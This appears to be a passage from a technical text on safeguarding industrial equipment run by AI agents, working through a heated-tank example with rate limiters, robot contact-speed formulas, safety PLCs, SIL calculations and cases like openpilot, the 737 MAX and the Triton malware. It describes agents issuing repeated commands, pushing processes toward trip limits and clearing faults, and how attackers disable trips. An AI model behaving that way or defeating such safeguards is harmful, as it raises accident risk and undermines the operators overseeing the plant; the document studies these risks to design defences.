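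Retrying after an error is often sensible for software, so an AI agent with a tool that clears faults could clear one and continue several times before a person had read the first error message. The reset for a safety trip should therefore be a physical control that the agent cannot operate, and the person who uses it should check the machine first.

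## Limits on size, speed, rate and force

The float switch can only allow the tank's heater to run or keep it off. A limit lets the action go ahead but caps its size, speed, rate or force, so the agent can keep running the tank while something outside its control restricts the effect of its mistakes.

### Clamping a command

The simplest limiter has two steps, and a PLC can repeat them in every cycle. First it clamps the requested value *r* to a permitted range, so that any request above the maximum becomes the maximum and any request below the minimum becomes the minimum. Then it clamps the change from its own previous output:

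*r*′ = min(max(*r*, *r*min), *r*max)

*u*ₖ = *u*ₖ₋₁ + min(max(*r*′ − *u*ₖ₋₁, −*R* · Δ*t*), *R* · Δ*t*)

Here *u*ₖ is the setpoint that the heater loop receives in cycle *k*, *R* is the maximum permitted rate of change, and Δ*t* is the cycle time. Suppose the tank's range is 20 to 95 °C, *R* is 2 °C a minute and the cycle lasts one second. If the agent writes 180 °C, the first step cuts it to 95 °C. The setpoint then rises from 80 °C by a thirtieth of a degree each second and reaches 95 °C after seven and a half minutes.

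The rate limit is still useful if someone has set the maximum too high. At 2 °C a minute, the rise from 80 °C to the trip at 120 °C takes at least 20 minutes, provided the liquid follows the setpoint. This more than triples the time available in a tank drained to 100 kg, where the heater could otherwise cause the same rise in less than six minutes. The limit adds no time in a full tank, because the heater needs about 56 minutes even at full power.

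Whether 20 minutes is enough depends on how quickly someone can detect the problem and respond. Suppose an alarm sounds at 85 °C, and the operator needs 13 minutes to notice it, understand it and cut the power by hand. With the rate limit, the alarm sounds after two and a half minutes and the operator finishes with about four minutes to spare. Without the limit, the operator of the drained tank is about eight minutes too late. In the Merrimack Valley, about 26 minutes passed between the control centre's first high-pressure alarm and the start of the shutdown at the station, so a 20-minute margin would not have been enough.

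The limiter acts only on a number in the PLC, so if the heater sticks at full power or the thermometer reads too low, the liquid warms as fast as the heater allows. A smaller heater would slow the rise in those cases too. To keep 100 kg of liquid in the tank from warming faster than 2 °C a minute, the heater could have no more than 14 kilowatts. But it would then take five hours to heat a full tank from 20 to 80 °C, compared with about 84 minutes for the 50-kilowatt heater.

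### Limits on the number of commands

The limiter caps how much the setpoint can change per minute. If it instead capped the change at 2 °C for each call of the agent's tool, ten calls in one minute could raise the setpoint by 20 °C. An agent can easily make too many calls, as one of Hofmann and colleagues' models did when it repeated an increase.

A slow response could also prompt extra commands. An agent that asks for 95 °C and reads a setpoint of 82 °C a minute later might conclude that its command had failed. Asking for another 15 degrees at that point does harm, although writing 95 again does not. The tool should return the value the limiter applied, with a message that the change is still in progress.

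Du and colleagues recommend limiting how often agents that operate scientific instruments may send commands, and restricting them to approved classes of commands. For the tank, a cap of one command a minute would prevent the agent from switching the stirrer on and off every few seconds, which could overheat its motor. It would also give an operator time to read each command. But the setpoint of 180 °C is a single command, so the cap would not block it. The cap should also exempt commands that stop a machine, because otherwise an agent that had used up its allowance could not switch the heater off.

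### How fast a robot may touch a person

For a robot working beside people, the limit has to be based on what the human body can tolerate. ISO published such limits in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard, incorporated most of that specification. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely share a space with a robot also depends on its tool, workpiece and program.

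One of the methods in the standard, power and force limiting, allows only gentle contact. The robot must already be moving slowly when it touches someone. Some early designs stopped the robot after it detected a collision, but according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), they reacted too slowly to reduce the first peak of force by much.

The highest permitted speed is

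*v* = *F* / √(*μ* · *k*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*H + 1/*m*R

where *F* is the force that the body part may experience, *k* its stiffness, and *μ* the combined effective mass of the body part (*m*H) and the robot (*m*R). Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the formula by treating the person and the robot as two masses with a spring between them. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the spring has absorbed an energy of ½ · *μ* · *v*². A spring under a force *F* stores *F*² / (2 · *k*), and setting the two equal gives the formula.

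The force limits draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers used slow, sustained pressure to measure the onset of pain at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice the force, except on the skull and face.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the values for each part of the body. Zanella and colleagues apply the limits to the Franka Emika Panda, a lightweight robot arm. The specification takes a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load, which gives 5.545 kg for this arm with nothing attached. The effective mass of the face is 4.4 kg, so *μ* is about 2.45 kg. With a force limit of 65 newtons and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the highest speed is

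65 / √(2.45 · 75,000) ≈ 0.15 metres a second

The same calculation gives very different limits for other parts of the body.

| Body part | Force limit, brief impact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed if free to move | Top speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Lower arm or wrist | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.32 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
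| Back or shoulder | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.02 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

The last column is for someone pinned against a wall or a table, who cannot recoil. The robot's whole effective mass then counts, and the doubled force limit no longer applies. ISO/TS 15066 also lowers the force limit in this case, but it keeps the formula for a body that can move. For the lower arm, this method gives 0.66 metres a second, almost twice the speed in the last column. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the official method may underestimate the danger of trapping.

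The specification uses a fixed estimate of the robot's mass, but the mass that a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's pose and direction of movement. The estimate is therefore usually too cautious, but it can be too low in some poses. The shape of the tool also matters, because a small contact area concentrates the force. A speed that is safe with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver. If an AI agent can choose the tool, the speed limit has to change with the tool or be safe for the most dangerous tool available.

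A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit has to move slowly enough to be safe if it hits the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that it could move more than ten times as fast if it could rule out both hitting the face and trapping the person.

A slow-moving robot can still be too fast for safe contact. The 2025 standard defines "reduced speed" as at most 250 mm a second, but the formula allows only 150 mm a second for contact with the face. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard also requires companies that install robots for contact work to measure the actual forces and pressures, and to protect the safety settings against unauthorised changes.

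### Keeping robots and people apart

Another method, speed and separation monitoring, aims to prevent contact. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops as that person approaches. The required distance, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets it out, is

*S* = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

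*S*h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, *S*r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*s is how far it moves while braking. *C* allows for a hand or arm reaching in before the sensor detects it, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Light curtains need a similar calculation, but here the system can repeat it while the robot works.

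*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives figures for a small arm, the UR5. The person approaches at 0.8 metres a second and the robot at 0.3. The robot takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers about 18 cm and the robot, if it brakes steadily, about 5 cm. Another 12 cm of allowances brings the required separation to about 35 cm. The approach speed was set low because the workspace was small. At 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed in ISO 13855, the required separation would be 53 cm.

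A robot can slow down gradually as a person approaches instead of stopping abruptly. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells with two zones around the robot. People outside the outer zone don't affect its speed. As someone moves from the outer boundary to the inner one, the robot's speed falls in proportion to the distance, reaching half at the midpoint. The robot stops if anyone enters the inner zone.

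A safety distance that was right at installation can become too short as brakes wear, loads change or dirt collects on the sensors. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot reacts 60 milliseconds later, brakes less strongly and measures distance less accurately, which increases the required distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. Most of the increase comes from the weaker brakes. A person standing two metres away would then be 86 cm too close, even though the behaviour of the person and the program had not changed.

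The method also works when a machine-learned controller moves the robot. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a monitoring program surrounds each section of the arm with a virtual sphere that grows with the arm's speed. The program recalculates the spheres ten times a second and does not need to predict what the controller will do next. Safety interventions made production take 11 percent longer.

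### openpilot's limits on steering and speed

Openpilot, open-source software from comma.ai, is a widely available example of limits around a learned model. It steers ordinary cars and controls their speed while a driver supervises. A neural network interprets the road on one computer. A separate microcontroller, the panda, connects that computer to the car's internal network and enforces the limits. comma's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network.

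*Safety*, a page in openpilot's documentation, sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. For steering, even the strongest permitted command takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways, which is about 2.5 metres per second squared if the acceleration is constant. In 2018 comma limited forward acceleration to 2 metres per second squared and braking to 3.5.

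The panda applies the same kind of clamp as the tank's limiter. In a car that accepts steering torque commands, for instance, its firmware can cap both the torque and how fast it changes. An interlock in the firmware also blocks control messages until the driver switches on cruise control, and again as soon as the driver presses the brake.

This safety code is small enough to test thoroughly, whereas nobody can test a neural network on every road scene. According to the documentation of *opendbc*, comma's software for communicating with cars, the firmware starts in a silent mode in which it sends nothing to the car. Tests cover the safety logic for each supported type of car and must run every line of it.

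The limits do not keep the car in its lane, because the panda has no information about where the road is. A wrong steering command within the limits could put the car partly into the next lane in about a second. The driver has to correct it, so openpilot also monitors the driver for distraction and gives a warning. A driver looking at a phone, like the Uber operator in Tempe, might well take longer than 0.9 seconds to respond.

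comma's safety model also depends on the driver in another way. The blog post says that in such a system "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver is already responsible for the car. In a driverless car, blocking every command would leave nobody steering.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had a limit on each automatic movement, but repeated movements could still add up to a dangerous total. This software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air.

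A single faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. On both flights the software repeatedly pushed the nose down when there was no need, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The two crashes killed 346 people (House Transportation Committee, 2020).

In the original design, each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position at the time. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, found that several commands together could tilt it so far that the pilots could not compensate with the elevator, the movable surface at the tail that they control with the column. If each activation moves the stabiliser by Δ and the pilots then reverse an amount *r*, its displacement after *n* activations is

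*x*ₙ = *n* · (Δ − *r*)

If the pilots reverse the whole movement each time, *r* equals Δ and no error accumulates, but if they reverse only two thirds of it, the error after six activations equals two full movements.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would reverse the whole movement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the aircraft's certification, reported that Boeing had therefore judged several false activations to be no worse than one. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) quotes the finding.

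Boeing also assumed that a pilot could respond in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and found the condition "catastrophic", according to CBS News. In 2016, an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked about repeated activations. The limit on each movement was therefore adequate only if pilots reacted quickly and completely every time.

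Boeing redesigned MCAS so that once it has activated in response to a steep angle, it cannot activate again until the sensors detect that the angle has returned to a low value. Boeing also limited the size of each command according to the stabiliser's final position. Previously, the software could add another fixed movement however far the stabiliser had already tilted.

If the tank's agent can send relative commands such as "raise by 2 °C", the tank needs the same two kinds of limit, a cap on each increase and the 95 °C maximum on the resulting setpoint. With only the cap, repeated increases could still raise the setpoint above 95 °C.

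Some effects accumulate without changing a setpoint. If the agent may drain at most 10 kg of liquid per command, 90 commands will leave only 100 kg in a full tank. For these effects, the limiter has to add up the recent actions and cap the total:

*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ ≤ *B*

where each *q* is the amount drained by one command in the past hour and *B* is the most that may leave the tank in an hour. A pump that gives a patient a drug needs such a cap too, since several permitted doses can add up to an overdose. The running total has to survive a restart of the agent, or restarting it would give it a fresh allowance.

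### Changing conditions, combined machines and emergencies

A fixed limit can be safe in one state of a machine and unsafe in another. The 95 °C maximum does not protect an almost empty tank, and a robot's speed limit may become too high when the robot picks something up. With a 3 kg load, the Panda's effective mass rises to about 8.5 kg, and the highest speed at which it can safely hit a trapped face falls from 0.10 to 0.08 metres a second. Engineers can set every limit for the worst case, which makes the machine slower, or use a command filter that adjusts the limit to the machine's state.

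Several machines can also create a danger together while each stays within its own limits. Suppose a site has 20 tanks, each with a 50-kilowatt heater, and an electricity supply of 600 kilowatts. If an agent restarts all the heaters at once after a power cut, they need 1,000 kilowatts and may cut the power again. Similarly, a robot may touch a person's freely moving lower arm at up to 1.32 metres a second, but if a second robot stands behind the arm, the arm is trapped and the limit falls to 0.34 metres a second.

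Separate agents could cause the same problems without any one of them making an obvious mistake. The site therefore needs a limit on the agents' combined actions, such as a controller that shares out the 600 kilowatts, or an interlock that stops two robots from working on opposite sides of a person.

Tight limits can make an emergency worse. A car travelling at 108 km/h needs about 129 metres to stop if it brakes at openpilot's 2018 limit of 3.5 metres per second squared. It needs 50 metres at 9 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that police thought possible on the road in Tempe. Uber's braking limits had the same drawback.

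Limits on how hard software can brake a car exist because a car that brakes hard for an imaginary obstacle may be hit from behind. A higher limit would allow faster reactions to real dangers, but also more violent reactions to false ones. The right limit depends on how often the software is wrong and on whether a driver or another system can brake harder.

The choice is easier for the tank. The limit of 2 °C a minute can apply to increases alone, so that the agent or an operator can lower the setpoint at once. The trip at 120 °C should cut the heater's power directly, because if it had to lower the setpoint through the limiter, the heater would keep running while the setpoint slowly fell.

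## Safety PLCs and safety instrumented systems

The trip that cuts the heater's power at 120 °C is the tank's safety instrumented system. The estimates so far are based on the assumption that it fails on about one demand in a hundred. Engineers calculate this figure from the failure rates of the trip's parts and the time between tests. The risk to the tank also depends on how often the trip is needed, which an AI agent could change a great deal.

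### Sensor, logic and final element

A safety instrumented system performs one or more safety functions, each with its own sensor, logic solver and final element, usually a valve or a breaker. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) gives the example of a storage tank that could overfill. The control system has a level sensor, a controller and a control valve. The safety system has a second level sensor, its own logic solver and a separate shutdown valve, so it can still stop the flow if the control valve sticks open.

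The heated tank's trip has its own thermometer, a safety PLC and a contactor in the heater's supply cable, separate from the contactor that the ordinary PLC switches. All three parts have to work, so when failures are rare and independent, the trip's probability of failure is roughly the sum of the probabilities for its parts.

The final element, such as a valve, often contributes most to the dangerous failure rate of a safety function. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses invented but realistic rates of 1 dangerous failure per million hours for a pressure sensor, 0.1 for the logic solver and 3 for the valve. HSE also finds that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip.

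HSE also advises that a trip signal should normally act directly on the final contactor. Many modern motor controls are programmable and receive commands as digital messages, which can introduce failures that are hard to predict. If the tank's trip only sent an "off" message to a programmable heater control, the trip would depend on a device whose settings the agent might be able to change.

### How a safety PLC differs from an ordinary one

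An ordinary PLC can fail with a heater's output stuck on, and the fault shows only when the PLC tries to switch the heater off. A safety PLC has extra hardware and software to find such faults. It typically runs its program on two processors and compares the results, tests its memory, and briefly interrupts each output to confirm that it can switch off. If a check fails, the safety PLC brings the equipment to its safe state without waiting for the temperature to get too high.

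The safety PLC can also check the wiring. Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If 4 milliamps stands for 0 °C and 20 for 200 °C, the trip point of 120 °C is 13.6 milliamps. A broken wire gives zero, which no real temperature can produce, so the safety PLC can treat it as a fault. HSE also recommends comparing the trip's reading with the control system's reading of the same quantity. This could have revealed the sensor error at Taum Sauk.

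These self-diagnostics divide dangerous failures, the ones that would stop the trip from working, into detected and undetected. If the tank's trip has 10 dangerous failures per million hours and the diagnostics catch 80 percent of them, the other 2 per million hours go undetected. That rate is 0.0175 a year, or about one undetected failure every 57 years.

Certification covers the safety PLC as a device and the methods for programming it, but the owner still has to choose the right limit. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Niedermaier, 2026), owners change control programs often but safety programs rarely, which makes it practical to test a safety program thoroughly and then leave it alone. Standards bodies are still working on whether the safety logic may itself contain AI.

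### Proof tests

A hidden failure remains until someone tests the trip or a real emergency requires it. To proof-test the tank's trip, a technician might heat its thermometer past 120 °C in a bath and confirm that the contactor opens. HSE expects tests to cover the whole chain, under the conditions of a real trip where possible. Moving a valve part of the way reveals some faults, but HSE does not count it as a proof test.

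Just after a good test, the probability that the trip has failed is close to zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to λ · *T* just before the next test, where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and *T* is the time between tests. The average probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is half of that:

PFD = λ · *T* / 2

With 2 failures per million hours and a test every 8,760 hours, or once a year, this gives

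0.000002 · 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

so the trip would fail on about one demand in 114. Testing every three months would lower the figure to 0.0022, and testing every three years would raise it to about 0.026.

Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with this failure rate passes about 56 yearly tests, on average, before one reveals a failure. If the trip were tested only every ten years, it would fail on about one demand in 12. Yet an owner who sees decades of clean results could easily conclude that the tests are a waste of money.

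The formula assumes a single chain of parts, a constant failure rate, and a test that finds every hidden failure. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a version for imperfect tests:

PFD = ½ · *C* · λ · *T* + ½ · (1 − *C*) · λ · *L*

Here *C* is the share of hidden failures that the test can detect and *L* is how long the equipment stays in service. If the yearly test detects 90 percent of them and the trip stays in service for 20 years, the result is about 0.025, nearly three times the simple figure. The increase is this large because the 10 percent that the test misses can stay hidden for years.

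The simple formula also leaves out time spent on repairs. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system with two channels (complete sets of parts), either of which can act alone, where a repair takes a month. If the owner disconnects both channels for the repair but keeps the process running, repairs contribute about 57 times as much to the PFD as hidden failures do. Stopping the process during the repair removes that contribution.

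### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. IEC 61511 applies the same levels to the process industry. The current edition of its main requirements dates from 2016, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). The failure measure used for a SIL depends on how often the function has to act. In low-demand mode, with no more than one demand a year, it is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). In high-demand mode, with more than one a year, it is usually the rate of dangerous failures.

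| Level | Low demand: average PFD | High demand: dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

*Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) explains the two measures with a car. An airbag may go unused for years, so the relevant measure is whether it works in a crash. The driver uses the brakes all the time, so almost any brake failure is immediately dangerous, and the relevant measure is how often they fail.

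With a PFD of 0.0088, the tank's trip barely falls within the SIL 2 range. If the yearly test is two months late, the average PFD rises above 0.01 and the trip drops to SIL 1. The trip must also meet the standards' rules for design, software development and fault tolerance, because programming errors and wrongly set limits are not random failures and have no meaningful rate per million hours.

High safety integrity levels (SILs) are rare. On an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues call reasonably typical, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They treat a requirement for SIL 3 or 4 as a sign that the process relies too heavily on its safety system and may need redesigning.

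### Voting and shared causes

If a single thermometer reads too low, the trip does not act when it should. If it reads too high, it causes a false trip, which stops production and forces a restart that may carry its own risks. Designers can reduce either problem by installing several sensors and requiring a certain number to agree. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both, because one bad thermometer can neither block a trip nor cause one.

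The figures below use Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas and assume that each thermometer has 0.5 hidden dangerous failures per million hours and is tested once a year. The last column also assumes that 10 percent of those failures come from a cause that affects all the thermometers at once.

| Arrangement | PFD, independent failures only | PFD, 10 percent shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
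| Either of two can trip | 0.000006 | 0.00022 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.0044 | 0.0042 |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.00002 | 0.00023 |

At Taum Sauk, someone changed the backup probes from the second arrangement to the third. If the probes fail independently, that change alone makes a missed stop hundreds of times more likely. The probes also shared a fault, because they were all mounted too high.

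Shared causes of failure remove most of the benefit of extra sensors. One technician might calibrate all three thermometers with the same faulty instrument, or all three might sit in a part of the tank that the stirrer doesn't reach. In the Merrimack Valley, the shared cause was the old main from which both regulators took their readings. If the thermometers failed independently, two-out-of-three voting would make a missed trip more than a hundred times less likely than with one thermometer. Shared causes reduce that improvement to about ninefold, and adding a fourth or fifth thermometer would hardly help. HSE recommends defending against such failures with different technologies, for instance by adding a mechanical relief valve to an electronic trip.

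Voting also improves only the components it is applied to. Suppose the tank's 2 hidden failures per million hours consist of 0.5 for the thermometer, 0.1 for the safety PLC and 1.4 for the contactor. If 10 percent of failures again have shared causes, replacing the one thermometer with three lowers the trip's PFD from 0.0088 to 0.0068. Adding a second contactor in series instead lowers it to 0.0033 and needs less equipment.

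### What an erratic agent does to the demand rate

Suppose a conventional controller drives the tank to 120 °C once in ten years. The hazard rate, here the frequency with which the tank overheats because its trip has failed, is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD:

0.1 · 0.0088 ≈ 0.0009 a year

or about once in 1,100 years.

Now suppose an agent takes over and drives the tank to 120 °C once a month, through unit errors, misread goals or repeated commands. The same multiplication gives 0.105 a year, or once in less than ten years. That is impossible, because the trip fails only once in 57 years and the tank is protected while the trip works. For frequent demands on a single chain of parts, King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, uses

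*H* = λ · (1 − e^(−*D* · *T* / 2))

where *H* is the hazard rate, *D* the number of demands a year, and λ and *T* are also in years. The equation goes back to older work on reliability, and Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* traces it to an IEC technical report as well.

| Demands a year | Hazard rate from simple multiplication | Hazard rate from King's equation | Average time between accidents |
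|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1,170 years |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0069 | 145 years |
| 12 | 0.105 | 0.0175 | 57 years |
| 120 | 1.05 | 0.0175 | 57 years |

When demands are rare, a technician usually finds a failed trip at the yearly test, before the next demand. With a demand every month, the next one almost always comes before the test, so nearly every hidden failure leads to an accident. The hazard rate therefore approaches the trip's failure rate, about 20 times the hazard rate under the conventional controller, even though nobody has changed the trip.

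The calculation assumes that demands arrive at random, that frequent trips do not wear out the contactor, and that the owner repairs the trip and resumes operation after each accident. King's equation also approximates each hidden failure as lasting half a year. Averaging over failures at different times of the year gives about 0.016 instead of 0.0175 for monthly demands, which hardly changes the comparison.

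Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the owner lets the agent continue. A sensible owner would investigate after the first trip or two. CISA and its partners recommend that processes run by AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. If a conventional controller took over the tank after every trip until someone found the cause, the agent could hardly make twelve demands a year.

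With monthly demands, the trip also moves to the high-demand column of the SIL table, where 2 failures per million hours is only SIL 1. Better parts alone would not raise it to SIL 2. IEC 61511 allows a single chain for SIL 2 in low-demand mode, but in high-demand mode it requires a design that still works after one fault, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out.

Some safety functions in the process industry already face high demand rates. King collected five sets of safety functions from oil and gas, chemical and pharmaceutical sites and found that 1 to 10 percent of the functions operated in high-demand mode. In one oil and gas project, operators expected about 22 demands a year on the function that protected a drum from excess pressure. That function needed only SIL 1 under the correct method, rather than the SIL 2 obtained by simple multiplication.

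Using the wrong formula therefore tends to cost money, because it overstates the danger. Assuming too few demands is worse. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a paper from the functional safety company exida, warns that the process industry cannot check a design's predicted demand rate before the plant runs. If the real rate is higher, accidents can happen at almost ten times the tolerable frequency even though the safety function meets its target. exida recommends designing for at least one demand every ten years, even if the calculation predicts fewer.

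For the same reason, HSE says that control system failures should not place demands on the protection system at a rate its designers did not anticipate. It also wants control systems to block or verify any operator command that might cause such a demand. An agent's commands need the same check, and the 95 °C limit in the PLC provides part of it.

Testing the trip more often is a poor remedy. According to Foord and colleagues, tests reduce accidents significantly only if they are at least twice as frequent as demands, and preferably five times. For the tank, that means 24 to 60 tests a year. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that a function with 20 demands a year would need about 36 tests a year to meet one target and about 359 to meet one ten times stricter. They call such a schedule unrealistic, partly because the tests themselves would wear out the equipment.

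A second channel helps more. Demands can then serve as tests, because checking both contactors after a trip will reveal one that has welded shut. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) simulated a two-channel system over a wide range of demand rates. When proof tests were rare, the hazard rate at first rose with the demand rate, then fell for a while because demands revealed single failures earlier. The benefit depends on staff recording each demand and checking every component afterwards.

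### Layers of protection

The trip may be one of several protections. Process engineers often draw a plant's safeguards as layers around the process. The control system and its operators form the innermost layer, followed by relief valves, alarms and safety instrumented systems, then measures that limit the damage, such as water sprays, and finally the emergency services. Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident will occur by multiplying the frequency of the event that starts it by the probability that each layer fails.

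A relief valve typically has a risk reduction factor of 100, according to Foord and colleagues, meaning that it fails on about one demand in a hundred. If the tank has a relief valve large enough for the full heater power, the valve lowers the frequency of a burst from 0.0175 to 0.000175 a year, even with an erratic agent. An alarm that an operator must answer reduces risk much less. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly about one time in ten, and accepts a figure of one in a hundred only after exceptional care with training and alarm design.

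These layers, too, must be independent. For example, if the agent summarises the tank's alarms for the operator and misreads the tank, it may also leave out the alarm that would reveal the mistake.

The standards allow an ordinary control system little credit as a protective layer. In a podcast on IEC 61511, the safety consultancy Kenexis explains that the control system's risk reduction factor may be at most 10. The podcast's main example is a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the control system turns the flame down to a minimum, and the safety system shuts the furnace off only if the flow stays low for too long. Turning the flame down avoids an expensive restart and adds some safety, but the owner has to document and test this function to claim even a factor of 10.

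A control system gets no credit for protecting against an accident that its own fault started. For example, if a failed sensor causes low flow, a protective action that uses the same sensor will not work. The standard also allows no more than two elements of one accident scenario to depend on the control system, counting the fault that starts the scenario.

For the tank, the agent's review of its own commands therefore gets no credit against the agent's errors. The owner might credit the 95 °C limit in the PLC with the factor of 10 if the agent cannot change the limit and the PLC did not cause the error. The limit would then reduce twelve dangerous commands a year to 1.2 demands on the trip. By King's equation, the hazard rate would fall only by about half, from 0.0175 to 0.008 a year, because there would still be more than one demand on the trip between yearly tests. A well-made limit might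 block far more than nine in ten dangerous commands, but the owner is not allowed to assume this without building it to the standards for a safety function.

### An agent that seeks out the limits

The figure of one demand in ten years comes from experience with faults such as broken sensors and failed circuit boards. HSE wants a control system's claimed failure rate to be based on operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data. There may be none of this evidence for an AI agent, and its behaviour may not resemble a random fault. For example, an agent told to finish batches quickly has a reason to work just below 120 °C, where a small disturbance is enough to trip the heater.

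The demand rate then depends on the agent's instructions and the model behind it. A new sentence in the prompt could raise the rate from one demand in ten years to one a week. An agent may also keep raising the temperature until something stops it. A working trip does so at 120 °C, but if the trip has failed, the temperature keeps rising. The accident then follows soon after the failure, so a yearly test is unlikely to find the fault in time to prevent it.

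A mistaken instruction can also affect many tanks at once, which random faults seldom do. If one agent runs 20 tanks and heats them all to 120 °C in the same hour, the probability that at least one trip fails is about 16 percent, even if the trips fail independently.

These objections undermine the estimate of how often demands occur, but not the estimate of how often the trip fails. A contactor is no more likely to weld shut because a bad command caused the heating. King's upper limit, the failure rate of the trip itself, therefore holds for any pattern of demands, as long as the agent cannot disable the trip or wear it out and the owner repairs the trip after an accident. A cautious designer can assume that a demand is always present and choose the trip by its failure rate alone. To keep overheating below once in 1,000 years without relying on other layers, the trip could have no more than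 about 0.11 hidden failures per million hours, roughly one-eighteenth of its current rate.

The upper limit no longer holds if an attacker disables the trip, a danger the Triton malware demonstrated. The text for the third edition of IEC 61508 sets requirements for deliberate attacks only in the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to security standards for the rest.

Designing for constant demand may be too pessimistic for many agents. Conventional optimising software also runs plants close to their limits, where production is often most profitable, and engineers have long experience of keeping a margin between it and those limits. An owner can do the same for an agent and count how often the safety system trips, but this evidence builds up slowly. If demands arrive at random, a year without one shows only that the rate is below about three a year, at 95 percent confidence. Showing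 that the rate is below one in ten years would take about 30 years without a demand, or one year on 30 similar tanks whose demands are independent. If the owner replaces the model every few months, much of that evidence may no longer apply.

A trip protects only against the hazard it measures, even if it never fails. In a nearly empty tank, its thermometer may stay below the 120 °C trip point while the heater beneath it burns out, and the trip's failure rate would not include that accident.

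## How the safeguards themselves are defeated

The failure rates for the tank's trip cover only parts that break by chance, so they leave out the possibility that a person or program changes what the trip does. In 2017, intruders gained the ability to change what the safety controllers did at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant escaped damage partly because the intruders made a mistake.

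### What a programmable safeguard depends on

The trip works only if its limit is correct, its thermometer reports the true temperature, its contactor opens, and its owner controls who may change its logic. At Taum Sauk the limit was wrong because the backup probes hung too high. At Natanz, Stuxnet took over the logic of the system that should have released excess gas.

In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, Lampe and Gold (2025) of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, sort digital attacks on a control loop by whether they change its inputs, its program or its outputs. They add that the harm also depends on the strength of whatever contains the process. In a closed tank of water, steam pressure is about 2 bar at 120 °C and about 10 bar at 180 °C. A tank built to hold well over 10 bar would survive the setpoint of 180 °C even if someone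 had disabled the trip.

Extra processors do little to protect against a changed program. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the Triconex safety controller, which runs the same logic on three processor modules and removes any module whose results differ from the other two. This catches a faulty module, but if someone loads a program with a trip point of 200 °C, all three modules will use that value and the controller won't remove any of them.

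The change may also go unnoticed, because the trip does nothing in normal running. If someone disables it six months before its next yearly test, the chance that the tank overheats before the test depends on how often the controller drives it to 120 °C. The chance is about 5 percent for a conventional controller that does so once in ten years on average, and more than 99 percent for an agent that does so once a month.

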